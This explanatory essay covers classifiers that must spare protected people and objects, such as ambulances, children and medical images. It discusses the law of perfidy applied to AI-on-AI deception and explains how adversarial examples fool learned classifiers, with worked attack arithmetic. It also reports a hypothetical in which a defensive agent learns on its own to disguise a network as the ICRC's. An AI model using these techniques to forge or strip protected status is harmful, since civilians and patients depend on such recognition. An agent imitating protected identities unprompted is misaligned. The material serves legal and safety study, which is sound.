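# Training AI to recognize protected categories that adversaries may spoof

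## What a protected category is, and what can go wrong in recognizing it

Some automated systems must withhold or change their usual action for certain protected people or things. Software that helps a military choose targets must pass over ambulances and hospitals, a social platform must treat a fourteen-year-old differently from an adult, and a filter that removes nudity should let a breast-cancer leaflet through. The part of such a system that sorts cases into protected and unprotected is its exemption classifier. Protection is valuable, so people with no right to it have a reason to imitate those who have one. People entitled to protection sometimes prefer to hide their status, and some have enemies who want to conceal it.

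### Status, mark and score

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), a Lieber Institute essay by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, opens with an imagined convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles emit the kind of transponder codes (radio identification signals) that humanitarian traffic uses, move like an evacuation, and have digital signatures that match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. A surveillance system flags the convoy as medical and recommends leaving it alone. Another system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and holds fire. The vehicles are actually unmanned carriers, and minutes later they release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), causing human casualties.

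Protected status, marks and score are three different things in this story. Protected status is whether the vehicles are entitled to be spared, whatever they look like, and these vehicles are not. Marks are any observable signs that people or machines take as evidence of protected status. Here they are the codes, the pattern of movement and the registry match, and all of them are present. The score is the number that the classifier computes from the marks, and it is high, as it should be given those marks. The classifier did not malfunction, but the vehicles showed the marks of protected status without having it.

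An ambulance is protected by international humanitarian law, although people talk as if the red cross painted on it provided the protection. In *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, Gillard (2026) distinguishes this legal protection from the emblem (a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on white), which only helps belligerents recognize whom they must spare. No rule obliges a medical unit to display the emblem.

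Some protected people have no mark. An enemy may ordinarily target a fighter, but not while the fighter is wounded and refrains from hostile acts. So his status can change within seconds, and change back. Gillard points out that some conduct that ends protection is easy to see, such as shooting from a hospital ward, but some is not. A patient on the phone may be talking to his mother or passing instructions to his unit. The staff of a civilian hospital are in no position to tell which, and footage from a drone is unlikely to show it either.

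### How a classifier learns, and where the threshold sits

A learned classifier learns to recognize ambulances from examples rather than starting with a rule about them. Its developers collect many examples, such as images, and label each one "medical" or "not medical". The program uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each image. At first the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. A training procedure compares each score with the correct label, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to bring the score closer to the label, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this across the collection many times. The developers then test the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training.

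Training produces a summary of whatever separated the two sets of pictures. If nearly all the medical vehicles in the collection were white vans on paved roads, white paint and asphalt will raise the score along with the red cross, even though nobody chose them as criteria.

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran an openly available object detector, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. The program draws a labeled box around each object it detects, and it detected the tents, trucks and red crosses. Where the box for a cross lies inside the box for a tent, software can use a simple rule to infer that the cross is on the tent. Related trials detected signs of surrender, including a person with a white flag and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These results are pictures of single successes,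 without error rates, so they show that recognition is possible but give little indication of how often it fails.

A score is not yet a decision. The designer also sets a threshold, and the system spares whatever scores above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor, of which 100 are medical and 900 military:

| Threshold | False denials (medical vehicles the system fails to spare) | False grants (military vehicles it spares) |
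|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 100 | 180 of 900 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better evidence. In the middle row, the system spares only 5% of the military vehicles, but they make up 45 of the 135 vehicles it spares, or a third, because so much of the traffic was military.

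Which row to choose depends on how bad each error is. Let D be the harm of a false denial and G the harm of a false grant, and suppose the score s is a trustworthy probability that the vehicle is medical. Sparing the vehicle then has an expected harm of (1 − s) × G, and refusing to spare it has an expected harm of s × D. Sparing does less expected harm whenever s is greater than G / (G + D). Someone who thinks that striking an ambulance is nine times as bad as letting a military truck go should therefore set the threshold at 0.1. How much worse one error is than the other is a value judgement that training data cannot supply. Platforms face the same choice on a different scale of harm. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes experiments with using more advanced AI to enforce the company's rules, while human experts write the policies and evaluate the systems.

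Adding a human operator also changes the balance between failing to recognize protected targets and wrongly sparing unprotected ones. Devitt and colleagues tabulate the outcomes for a weapon that fires only if neither the operator nor the machine judges the target to be protected. A protected target is hit only when both miss its status, while an unprotected one is spared when either mistakes it for protected. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator overlooks 10% of protected targets and the machine 20%, and that the operator wrongly spares 5% of unprotected targets and the machine 10%. If their mistakes are independent, together they overlook 2% of protected targets and wrongly spare 14.5% of unprotected ones. Devitt and colleagues call the arrangement a safety net, which is fair for false denials of protection, and they expect wrongly cancelled strikes to be infrequent unless an adversary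 causes them on purpose. But the 2% figure depends on independence, and the operator's and machine's mistakes are not independent when both are looking at the same dusty infrared image.

### Four manipulations

**Forgery**, as in the case of the convoy, occurs when an unprotected party presents a mark to be spared. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes a press report that photographs of a Colombian hostage rescue showed a member of the military-led team wearing a bib with the Red Cross symbol. The team was posing as an aid group so that the rebels would hand over their captives. In age checks, the forger is an adult who poses as a child to enter a space meant for children. In content moderation, the forger is someone who puts a clinical caption on pornography.

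In **concealment**, by contrast, protected people hide their own mark. An everyday example is a child who claims to be an adult. Medics do this too. According to the Chatham House paper, after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medical personnel not display the emblem, judging them safer without it. In interviews that Gyllencreutz and Chumachenko report, people who evacuate casualties in wartime described hiding their vehicles and altering the colours and lighting. The online counterpart would be a sex educator who misspells anatomical words because she suspects the correct spellings get her posts removed.

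In **stripping**, an adversary makes a protected person or thing look unprotected to the system. Devitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical campaign to make a hospital's symbols unreadable to cameras or infrared sensors, so that a military relying on its drone feed mistakes the hospital for a legitimate target. Online, an adult who wants a child's account to go unnoticed can register it with an adult's birth date, and someone hostile to a health charity can cut the caption off its video, repost the clip and report it as indecent.

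**Misuse of a genuine mark** requires no forgery. The Case Matrix Network cites a law report on the trial of Heinz Hagendorf, who was charged after the Second World War with firing at American soldiers from an ambulance displaying the Red Cross. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia deploys ambulances as military transports in occupied Horlivka* (2026) reports a Ukrainian allegation by Petro Andriushchenko, the head of a watchdog group, that Chechen fighters ride in the city's civilian ambulances and that Ukrainian forces have struck such vehicles for that reason. In content moderation, an example would be a real surgical photograph in a gallery of sexual images. Age checks have no exact counterpart, because a child can't stop being a child. The closest case is an adult using an account that a real child verified.

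| Manipulation | Who manipulates | Who is harmed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | An unprotected party | Whoever held back; later, genuine bearers of the mark | False grant |
| Concealment | The protected person | Usually that same person | False denial |
| Stripping | An adversary of the protected person | The protected person | False denial |
| Misuse of a genuine mark | Whoever controls the marked thing | Whoever held back; patients and crews nearby | False grant |

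Forgery and misuse can look the same from outside. In Afghanistan, the armed opposition sent ambulances packed with explosives and bearing the protective emblems through security cordons. According to the ICRC training course *The emblems*, one such attack killed twelve people at a police compound in Kandahar on 7 April 2011. The vehicle would have looked the same to the guards whether it was a real ambulance or a repainted van.

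The harm also extends beyond the cordon. An ICRC official said at the time that such deceptions endanger medical staff in hospitals and rural clinics. *Protection of medical personnel in armed conflicts* (Goniewicz and Goniewicz, 2013) makes the stronger claim that abuse of the emblems had made the people entitled to protection as much of a target as military units, but it gives no counts to support the comparison. A plausible mechanism, shown in the threshold table, is that people who have just suffered from false grants will demand a higher score next time and so wrongly deny protection to more real medics.

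### Genuine marks and missing marks

Even a recognizer that reads every red cross through smoke and rejects every counterfeit can lead a system to make a mistake. If a registered ambulance is carrying six riflemen, the recognizer correctly reports a genuine mark, and the system spares a vehicle that is moving fighters. The cross doesn't show what the ambulance is being used for. Authentication, which means checking that an authority issued the mark to this bearer, doesn't help either, because an authority did issue it. Only evidence about the vehicle's cargo or conduct could reveal the misuse.

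The same gap leaves room for accusations. In March 2026 the Israeli military said that Hezbollah was using ambulances extensively for military purposes and warned that it might strike them. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that the military gave no evidence and that Hezbollah denied the charge. By then, Israeli strikes had killed at least 26 medics and first responders in under two weeks, according to the Lebanese health ministry. *IDF publishes footage it says shows Hezbollah using ambulances for terror activity* (Fabian, 2026) later presented military footage of weapons inside ambulances that bore the logo of a paramedic group affiliated with Amal, an ally of Hezbollah. The footage comes from one party to the conflict and is evidence about those vehicles, not about how common the practice was. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) describes a general pattern in which some parties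 misuse hospitals to hide military activity and others often claim misuse to justify attacking hospitals.

Even proven misuse of a hospital does not by itself permit an attack on it. A hospital loses its specific protection only after a warning goes unheeded. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, also distinguishes the harmful acts that end a medical unit's special protection from the test of whether the unit is a military objective. A rule that removes the exemption as soon as misuse is detected omits both the warning and the military-objective test.

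A missing emblem is equally weak evidence, because an unmarked hospital is still protected. Armed forces sometimes leave a medical post unmarked because a red cross would reveal the camouflaged unit beside it, and some medical organizations have stopped marking vehicles for fear of drawing fire. If every medical vehicle in the training data carries an emblem, a classifier can easily learn to treat a missing emblem as strong evidence that a vehicle is not medical. It will then give the lowest scores to medical vehicles whose crews removed the emblem to avoid being attacked.

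### Honest error and deliberate deception

Recognition often fails even when nobody is trying to deceive. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which resulted from human error. People missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters. US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 although the organization had reported its location. Darkness, dust and cloud hide a painted emblem, and an infrared sensor may not pick out a coloured marking even on a clear day. Some clinics are in tents that are hard to tell apart from other tents.

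Errors of this sort depend on the weather, the sensor and unusual cases. Nobody causes them on purpose, so a developer can estimate their rate from a representative sample, and the estimate will roughly hold while conditions stay the same. The estimate fails when someone is trying to deceive the classifier. Suppose that 1% of vehicles in ordinary traffic happen to have a design that fools it, which makes the error rate 1%. An adversary who discovers the design will build nothing else, and the error rate among hostile vehicles will climb towards 100% even though the classifier hasn't changed. White, Kwik and Velenczei, in the Lieber Institute essay, stress that an opponent can map and probe a system that applies a rule reliably, and can copy a trick that works once across a whole fleet. The trick need not look like a mark to a human eye, since an adversarial example (an input altered on purpose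 so that a learned classifier gives the wrong answer) can exploit any pattern that the classifier picked up in training.

Checking marks against each other helps catch careless forgers. Devitt and colleagues give the example of a tank with a red cross on its side, which still has a tank's silhouette and no humanitarian beacon. But the convoy at dusk had the right codes, movements and registry entries, and raising the threshold may do little against an opponent that thorough. If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a forged convoy tuned to score 0.97 still passes, while a real ambulance with mud over its cross that passed before now fails.

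## Perfidy, and whether a machine can be its victim

The law of war allows much deception. An army may hide its tanks under netting or build plywood ones to draw fire. It may not pretend to surrender in order to lure its enemy into the open and kill him, because that trick works only on an enemy who respects the law. This kind of betrayal is called perfidy. The convoy that posed as medical traffic before releasing its munitions looks like perfidy, except that it deceived only computers. How much this matters depends on the wording of the rule, which is narrower than the everyday idea of treachery.

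### What Article 37 requires

The rule's modern form is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as inviting an adversary's confidence that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection or requires him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence".

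Perfidy requires an act that invites an adversary's confidence. A sniper who lies in a ditch calling for a medic commits such an act, but one who only lies still does not. The confidence must also concern legal protection, either the victim's own or the enemy's. An officer who walks out to a sham truce believes that the law protects him, and a soldier who lowers his rifle when an enemy raises his hands believes that the law protects the enemy. A general who trusts a double agent's map is not a victim of perfidy, because he is deceived about terrain and not about legal protection. The treaty's examples, which the Case Matrix Network sets out in its guide to proving the crime, include feigned surrender, feigned wounds, feigned civilian status and the use of United Nations or neutral uniforms.

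To commit perfidy, a person must already intend to betray the adversary's trust when he invites it. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then panics and shoots a guard, has given up his protection but probably has not committed perfidy.

Finally, someone must die, suffer injury or fall captive as a result. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that the article does not cover the same trickery when it destroys only a building or a car. The person deceived need not be the person harmed. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial but influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy to say that it will surrender at a certain place, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept. The unit has broken the rule even if none of those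 soldiers knew of the email, because it deceived whoever sent them.

The law is unsettled on whether a failed attempt counts as perfidy. Article 37 does not mention failed attempts, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says the prohibition covers them, and the *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts disagreed. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) calls it illogical to excuse a fighter who feigns civilian status and then misses, since he too has made civilian appearance less trustworthy. Corn concedes that prosecutions for perfidy of any kind are rare.

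States also disagree about which harms count. Under the Protocol, a fake ambulance crew that takes soldiers prisoner without hurting anyone breaks Article 37. The United States does not accept that capture belongs in the rule, and according to Price most of the *Tallinn* experts agreed. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which still apply alongside the Protocol, forbid only killing or wounding "treacherously", and the statute of the International Criminal Court also omits capture. American practice is not wholly consistent, since the US statute on military commissions does list capture.

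### Ruses, emblems and lost protection

Lawyers call the permitted deceptions ruses, and Article 37 gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse can be as cunning and deadly as perfidy, but it doesn't work by making the enemy think that the law protects someone. An army may even use its enemy's passwords. At sea, a warship may approach under a false flag as long as it raises its own before opening fire, but sending a false distress signal and then attacking is perfidy. Henderson and colleagues discuss the GhostSwimmer, a five-foot underwater drone that swims like a fish, which the US Navy tested in 2014. They regard this disguise as closer to camouflage because combatants owe fish no legal protection.

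Feigned civilian status is harder to separate from camouflage, because the background in a city is civilian. A soldier may blend into a wall but not pose as one of the crowd. After reports that a bomb in an ordinary-looking car had killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008, lawyers disagreed over whether disguising a weapon as a civilian object was perfidy. Copying humanitarian transponder codes, as the convoy's owners did, goes further than using an ordinary-looking vehicle.

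Article 38 separately prohibits improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, even if no one is harmed. Suppose a small party raises a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. As Price explains, this meets the definition of perfidy and breaks Article 38, but it doesn't break Article 37 because no one is killed or captured. The treaty prohibits only deliberate misuse of the truce flag, but has no such condition for the red cross. Article 38 doesn't cover a soldier disguised as a civilian, because civilians have no emblem.

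The rules on when a hospital loses its protection concern how people use a genuinely protected place, whether or not they deceive anyone. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, a warning must come first, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A unit does not lose protection because its guards carry light weapons, because wounded soldiers are in its beds, or because staff have taken rifles from those soldiers and not yet handed them over. Therefore, even if an image classifier correctly detects weapons inside a clinic, that alone is not evidence of misuse.

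Fighters who shoot from a real ambulance, as prosecutors alleged Heinz Hagendorf did, misuse its protective emblem. If they hit someone who held fire because of the emblem, they may also have committed perfidy.

### What to do in doubt

Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is unsure whether one of these is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The presumption does not extend to every unidentified vehicle.

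Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the rule on people applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US Department of Defense long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to instruct commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

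The treaty doesn't specify a numerical threshold for the probability of being a civilian above which a system should spare someone. A designer who read Article 50 literally would set it near zero, so that the system spared anyone with even a slight chance of being a civilian, but one who followed the British declaration could set it higher.

A forger can also succeed by creating doubt. If a gunner thinks the forger's truck may well be an ambulance and holds fire because the rules require it, the trick has worked. Article 37 describes a belief about an obligation to protect, and a person can hold that belief while quite unsure what he is looking at.

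### Two disguised operations

The Colombian hostage rescue in which a soldier wore a Red Cross bib took place on 2 July 2008. Disguised soldiers landed a white helicopter among FARC guerrillas, who handed over fifteen hostages for what they thought was a transfer. Two rebel commanders came aboard, and the soldiers overpowered them in the air. No one died, and the government presented the rescue as a triumph of deception. President Álvaro Uribe later apologized to the ICRC, saying that a nervous soldier had put on the bib against orders. The FARC blamed the rescue on betrayal by the two captured commanders.

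The soldiers invited confidence in a humanitarian mission, meant to betray it, and took two prisoners by doing so. This appears to meet every element of Article 37, but the article applies to international conflicts and this one was internal. Henderson and colleagues consider the customary law on perfidious capture unclear, and the International Criminal Court's statute covers only killing and wounding. The bib is easier to judge because the treaty on internal conflicts also forbids improper use of the emblem, whether or not the rebels noticed it.

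In the second case, on 30 January 2024, Israeli forces disguised as medical staff and civilians entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and shot dead three Palestinian men. The Israeli military said the men were militants using the hospital as a hideout, and that one had been planning an attack. Hospital officials said the forces shot the men as they slept, and that one was a patient with partial paralysis. Palestinian armed groups claimed the men as members.

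Israel's account bears on whether the men were lawful targets, but it does not rebut a charge of perfidy, because the rule also protects people whom the enemy may otherwise kill. The difficult element is confidence, because a sleeping man forms no belief about who is in the corridor. The disguise worked on nurses, visitors and perhaps lookouts, but only lookouts would clearly count as adversaries. A group of UN human rights experts nevertheless described the operation as perfidy on its face. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so the charge would have to rest on customary law or on the older ban on treacherous killing, which does not define treachery.

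### The case for a human victim

The argument for leaving machines out of Article 37 is that perfidy requires an adversary who gains confidence and comes to believe something. Confidence and belief are states of mind, and a classifier has no mind. On this view, a party that deceives only a classifier has not committed perfidy.

Price defends the argument mainly from the text. An adversary can be a soldier, a unit or a whole army, but it is always made up of people. Nobody can kill or injure an object, and soldiers "seize" equipment rather than capture it. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the US statute both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

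In Price's main example, an enemy prepares the ground before a war by sending malicious software, disguised as a manufacturer's update, to the internet-connected pacemakers of military officials. The devices install it and later malfunction, killing some of the officials. Most of the *Tallinn* experts thought a case like this would be perfidy. A minority disagreed, arguing that confidence requires a human being, and Price sides with them.

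Price then varies the facts in ways that challenge his own view. If the patient has to approve the update on a phone, the enemy has deceived a person, and Price accepts that this is perfidy. He says it is not perfidy if the pacemaker accepts updates automatically, even if the malware first switches the setting to automatic so that the patient never gets to choose. Price admits that this can seem arbitrary, but he answers that the rule exists to preserve trust between people at war, and that killing a combatant without deceiving anyone does not reduce that trust.

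The pacemaker example suits his argument. The pacemaker's software checks only whether an update meets certain technical conditions, not whether the law protects anything, so it would be odd to say it mistook malware for a civilian. An exemption classifier, however, is designed to identify what the law protects, and its output determines whether a weapon fires.

Price also compares computers to passwords, arguing that an army should guard its own systems rather than expect the law of war to protect them. But he says the law treats flags and uniforms differently from passwords because they don't work if their owners conceal them or keep changing them. The same is true of the marks an exemption classifier detects, since a medical convoy has to broadcast codes that its enemy can recognize.

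He does consider a weapon that can tell civilians from combatants, and an enemy who defeats it with stickers that only a machine would classify as a red cross. He would rather extend the rule on emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. That would cover the stickers but not a pattern that a machine classifies as "civilian", because there is no civilian emblem.

### Reliance without belief

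White, Kwik and Velenczei, who devised the convoy example, agree that a fooled system neither believes nor trusts, but they deny that this settles the matter. In their view, the rule exists to keep the signals of protection reliable enough for armies to act on them. They therefore test whether the deception induced the other side to behave as the law requires towards a protected person or thing. If a system classifies a vehicle as medical and for that reason suppresses an otherwise lawful attack, it has relied on the signal in the relevant sense. They add that the opposite reading would reward armies for building machines that ignore protective marks.

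Their definition of AI-to-AI perfidy is deliberately narrow. One system must simulate a protected cue aimed at the opposing system's means of recognition, and the deceiver must exploit the restraint this induces to harm people. The intent must come from the people who designed or operated the deceiving system. The convoy meets all these conditions if its owners planned the trick.

The question is close, and one of the three had earlier leaned the other way. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred the view that nobody can fool a machine, since it only executes its programming. He also allowed for the view that an autonomous weapon is an extension of its owner's will and the owner is the one deceived.

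This disagreement would not arise in many real cases. If an operator cancels a strike because of a classifier's label on a screen, a person has believed that the law protected the target. The emailed surrender shows that this person need not be among the victims. The hard case is one like the convoy's, where one machine's output goes directly into another's decision to hold fire.

For that case, the functional reading better explains what states owe one another. It can accommodate the worry that a classifier only weighs probabilities, because Article 50 also requires human attackers to hold back when in doubt. The reading is harder to apply in criminal trials, because the International Criminal Court must construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and White, Kwik and Velenczei do not deal with the phrase "one or more persons". A state could plausibly breach Article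 37 by deceiving a machine even if no individual could be convicted for it.

### Noise, unknown labels and tricks that nobody planned

A deceiver can get a machine to treat something as protected without sending any signal that a person would recognize as a claim to protection. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a system that broadcasts what seems to be random noise, which the opposing system identifies as a medical convoy. A military cyber-agent might also spare a network because its traffic resembles an aid organization's. They argue that the wrong is the same if someone engineered the input to produce the protected classification and then exploited that classification. Article 37 has never required an official sign, and a man feigning wounds displays none. Still, the treaty's examples all involve something that a person on the other side could understand. With noise, the only evidence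 of a claim to protection is what the deceiver meant the machine to conclude.

The deceiver may not even know which label the enemy's system has assigned. Engineers might discover a fabric pattern that stops an enemy's guns from firing at whoever wears it, and see only that it works. The pattern is camouflage if the label is "tree", but it starts to look like perfidy if the label is "civilian". Kwik thinks that intent to abuse the law would be easier to establish against an adversary who deliberately forces a protected label than against one who wants only to avoid the label "soldier". Development records might help establish that intent, since they could show whether engineers tuned the pattern to raise the score for a particular label.

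The accused state usually holds such records. It can claim that its system's deception was an unforeseen by-product of training, and testing that claim requires forensic access to the system, which may have destroyed itself in the attack.

Sometimes the excuse might be true. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider agents that defend military networks and learn by trial and error. In their scenario, an agent meant to minimize successful attacks learns from past data that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone. It can already set up decoys, so it disguises the network as the ICRC's without being told to. Kwik and Wiese give no example of an agent that has done this, but each of the abilities involved is ordinary for such agents.

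This is not perfidy, because no human intended a betrayal and a purely defensive disguise harms nobody. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it is still improper use of the emblem, because that prohibition applies regardless of intent and whether the disguise fools a person or a machine. Their conclusion is strongest when the decoy displays a red cross. Lawyers dispute whether a domain name or an internet address counts as an emblem, and the *Tallinn* experts disagreed about an email that falsely appears to come from an ICRC address. If the agent disguised the network as an ordinary civilian one purely for defence, it would probably break neither rule.

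Kwik and Wiese recommend further training agents on which identities they must not imitate, along with digital emblems that are hard to forge. The law is less clear if a developer foresees the risk and does nothing. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open whether such recklessness should be enough.

### The turtles

An adversary can also deceive a classifier to get protected people killed. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines a town occupied by a country called Alpha, whose AI-powered sentry guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Alpha's opponent, Beta, covers turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the guns' software identify them as rifles. A market vendor hands out the figurines, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying them home. The outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. The story is fictional, but researchers at the Massachusetts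 Institute of Technology had already 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with around 90% certainty.

Beta has not committed perfidy, because it led no one to grant protection. Instead, it caused the guns to stop recognizing protected people as civilians. Beta also fired no shots, so the legal question is whether giving away a toy can be an attack.

Whether Alpha or Beta counts as the attacker determines who must weigh the harm to the villagers. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and lawyers increasingly include acts that are harmless in themselves but have violent effects, such as some cyber operations. An attacker must direct the attack only at military targets, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce that harm. A party that is only using a countermeasure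 must take constant care to spare civilians, but need not weigh the harm to them against the military advantage. If Alpha and Beta can each say that the other was the attacker, neither will weigh that harm.

Kwik's test looks at what the adversary intended or could reasonably foresee. He sorts deceptions into five strategies, using "false positive" for a weapon that engages something it should not and "false negative" for one that passes over an enemy:

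| Strategy | What the adversary wants | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon fires on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | The weapon spares the adversary's forces | Normally no |
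| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The turtle figurines cause a false positive, in which civilians are mistaken for targets. Because Beta wanted Alpha's guns to kill villagers, handing out the figurines was itself an attack by Beta. It violated the ban on attacking civilians, and those responsible may have committed a war crime.

Now suppose Beta had not cared what the guns shot at, as long as they used up their ammunition while its soldiers advanced. Kwik would still call the turtles an attack, because anyone who hands them out at a market can foresee who will be carrying them. He goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 study by legal experts. The manual treats the interfering party as responsible if it chooses the target or intends indiscriminate fire, but seems to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner if the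 interfering party only foresees such fire. Kwik's reason is that even a careful owner may have no way to notice a pattern that is invisible to people, whereas the party that made the pattern knows about it.

The harm might also have been too remote to foresee if Beta had secretly corrupted the guns' training data months earlier, without knowing where or when Alpha would deploy them. Kwik admits that the required degree of certainty is hard to specify.

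None of this fully excuses Alpha. It must monitor its guns and intervene when they behave strangely, although Kwik limits Alpha's responsibility to deceptions it could foresee and identify. If a gun shoots several shoppers in a row, Alpha has reason to switch it off, whatever the cause.

In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, writes that a state that takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm has probably become the attacker. He thinks a state that only deflects the missile, without aiming it at anything else, probably has not. He expects many cases in between to be difficult. The turtles are one of these cases in terms of control, since Beta never operated the guns, but they determined who the victims were, which a deflection does not do.

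### The sunglasses

In another of Kwik's scenarios, Beta gives its soldiers sunglasses that make Alpha's autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff. This is forgery, but handing out the glasses is not normally an attack because it makes the tank less violent. Some lawyers would call it an attack if it seriously impaired Alpha's military capacity, but that would make little legal difference because the glasses add little risk to civilians.

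Whether the soldiers commit perfidy depends on what they do next. If they walk up to the tank and blow it up with nobody inside, they have killed, injured and captured no one, so Article 37 does not apply on any reading. Their act also falls outside the definition of AI-to-AI perfidy, which requires harm to human beings. If they walk past the tank and shoot the troops behind it, White, Kwik and Velenczei would call it perfidy if Beta meant to exploit a protected status. Price would not, unless a person had also been deceived.

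The rule on emblems may not apply, because the soldiers display no red cross that anyone can see, and the words "ICRC staff" exist only in the output of Alpha's software. Price's proposed extension covers images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, but it is unclear whether it would cover a pattern that produces the label without resembling the emblem. Soldiers who use the glasses only to destroy an unmanned tank may therefore break no settled rule, even though they give Alpha a reason to distrust the next person its system identifies as an aid worker.

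Kwik also imagines Beta tricking Alpha's system into detecting dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that Alpha calls off a strike as disproportionate. The law forbids using human shields because it puts real people in danger, but here the roof is empty. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, though he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

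## How a learned classifier is fooled

An alteration that a person would ignore, or not see at all, can change a learned classifier's answer. Kwik's imaginary sunglasses exploit this real weakness. The reason for it can be seen in the simplest kind of classifier.

### Many small changes, one large shift

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds up the results. If x stands for the pixels and w for the weights, the score is

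w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and a score above zero means "protected".

An adversary who wants a higher score can brighten the pixels that have positive weights and darken those that have negative ones. If no pixel may change by more than ε, pixel i can add at most ε × |wᵢ| to the score, and the whole picture can add at most ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, if the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the shift can reach 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. That takes a military truck from −0.5 to +0.5, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the range from black to white. The opposite changes take an ambulance from +0.5 to −0.5, so an adversary can use this method for both forgery and stripping.

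*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation and also points out that random noise has little effect, because its changes to the score cancel out on average. If all 10,000 weights have a size of 0.01, random changes of 0.01 up or down typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the chosen changes achieve. A classifier can therefore cope well with dust and sensor noise and still fail against someone who knows which way to change each input.

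An adversary can also change a few pixels a lot. Altering 100 of the 10,000 pixels by the full range from black to white can move the score by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0. A conspicuous patch covering 1% of the picture can therefore move the score as much as an invisible change to all of it.

### What carries over to deep networks

Most current classifiers are deep networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them. For any picture, software can calculate how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. These sensitivities play the same role as the weights in a single weighted sum, so an adversary can use them to decide how to alter the picture. Training uses nearly the same calculation to adjust the network's weights.

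Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. If a system spares only what scores above 0.9, that high threshold would do little to prevent errors like these.

The exact sum does not carry over to deep networks. A linear classifier has the same weights for every picture, but a deep network's sensitivities change as the picture changes, so they predict the shift reliably only for very small alterations. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the path from a normal picture to its altered version, and found that the response was far from a straight line, even less straight than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this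 refutes the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That is a fair objection to the claim that networks fail because they are too linear, though the attacks still work. Unlike linear classifiers, deep networks can in principle hold their score steady around each training picture, but ordinary training doesn't push them to do so. The next section covers defences that try to.

### Objects that survive a change of view

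Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel, while someone standing on a road controls only what the camera looks at. As the camera moves, a pattern on an object turns, shrinks and changes colour in the image, and finely tuned alterations soon stop matching what the network is sensitive to. For a few years this made it reasonable to think that real objects were safe from such attacks.

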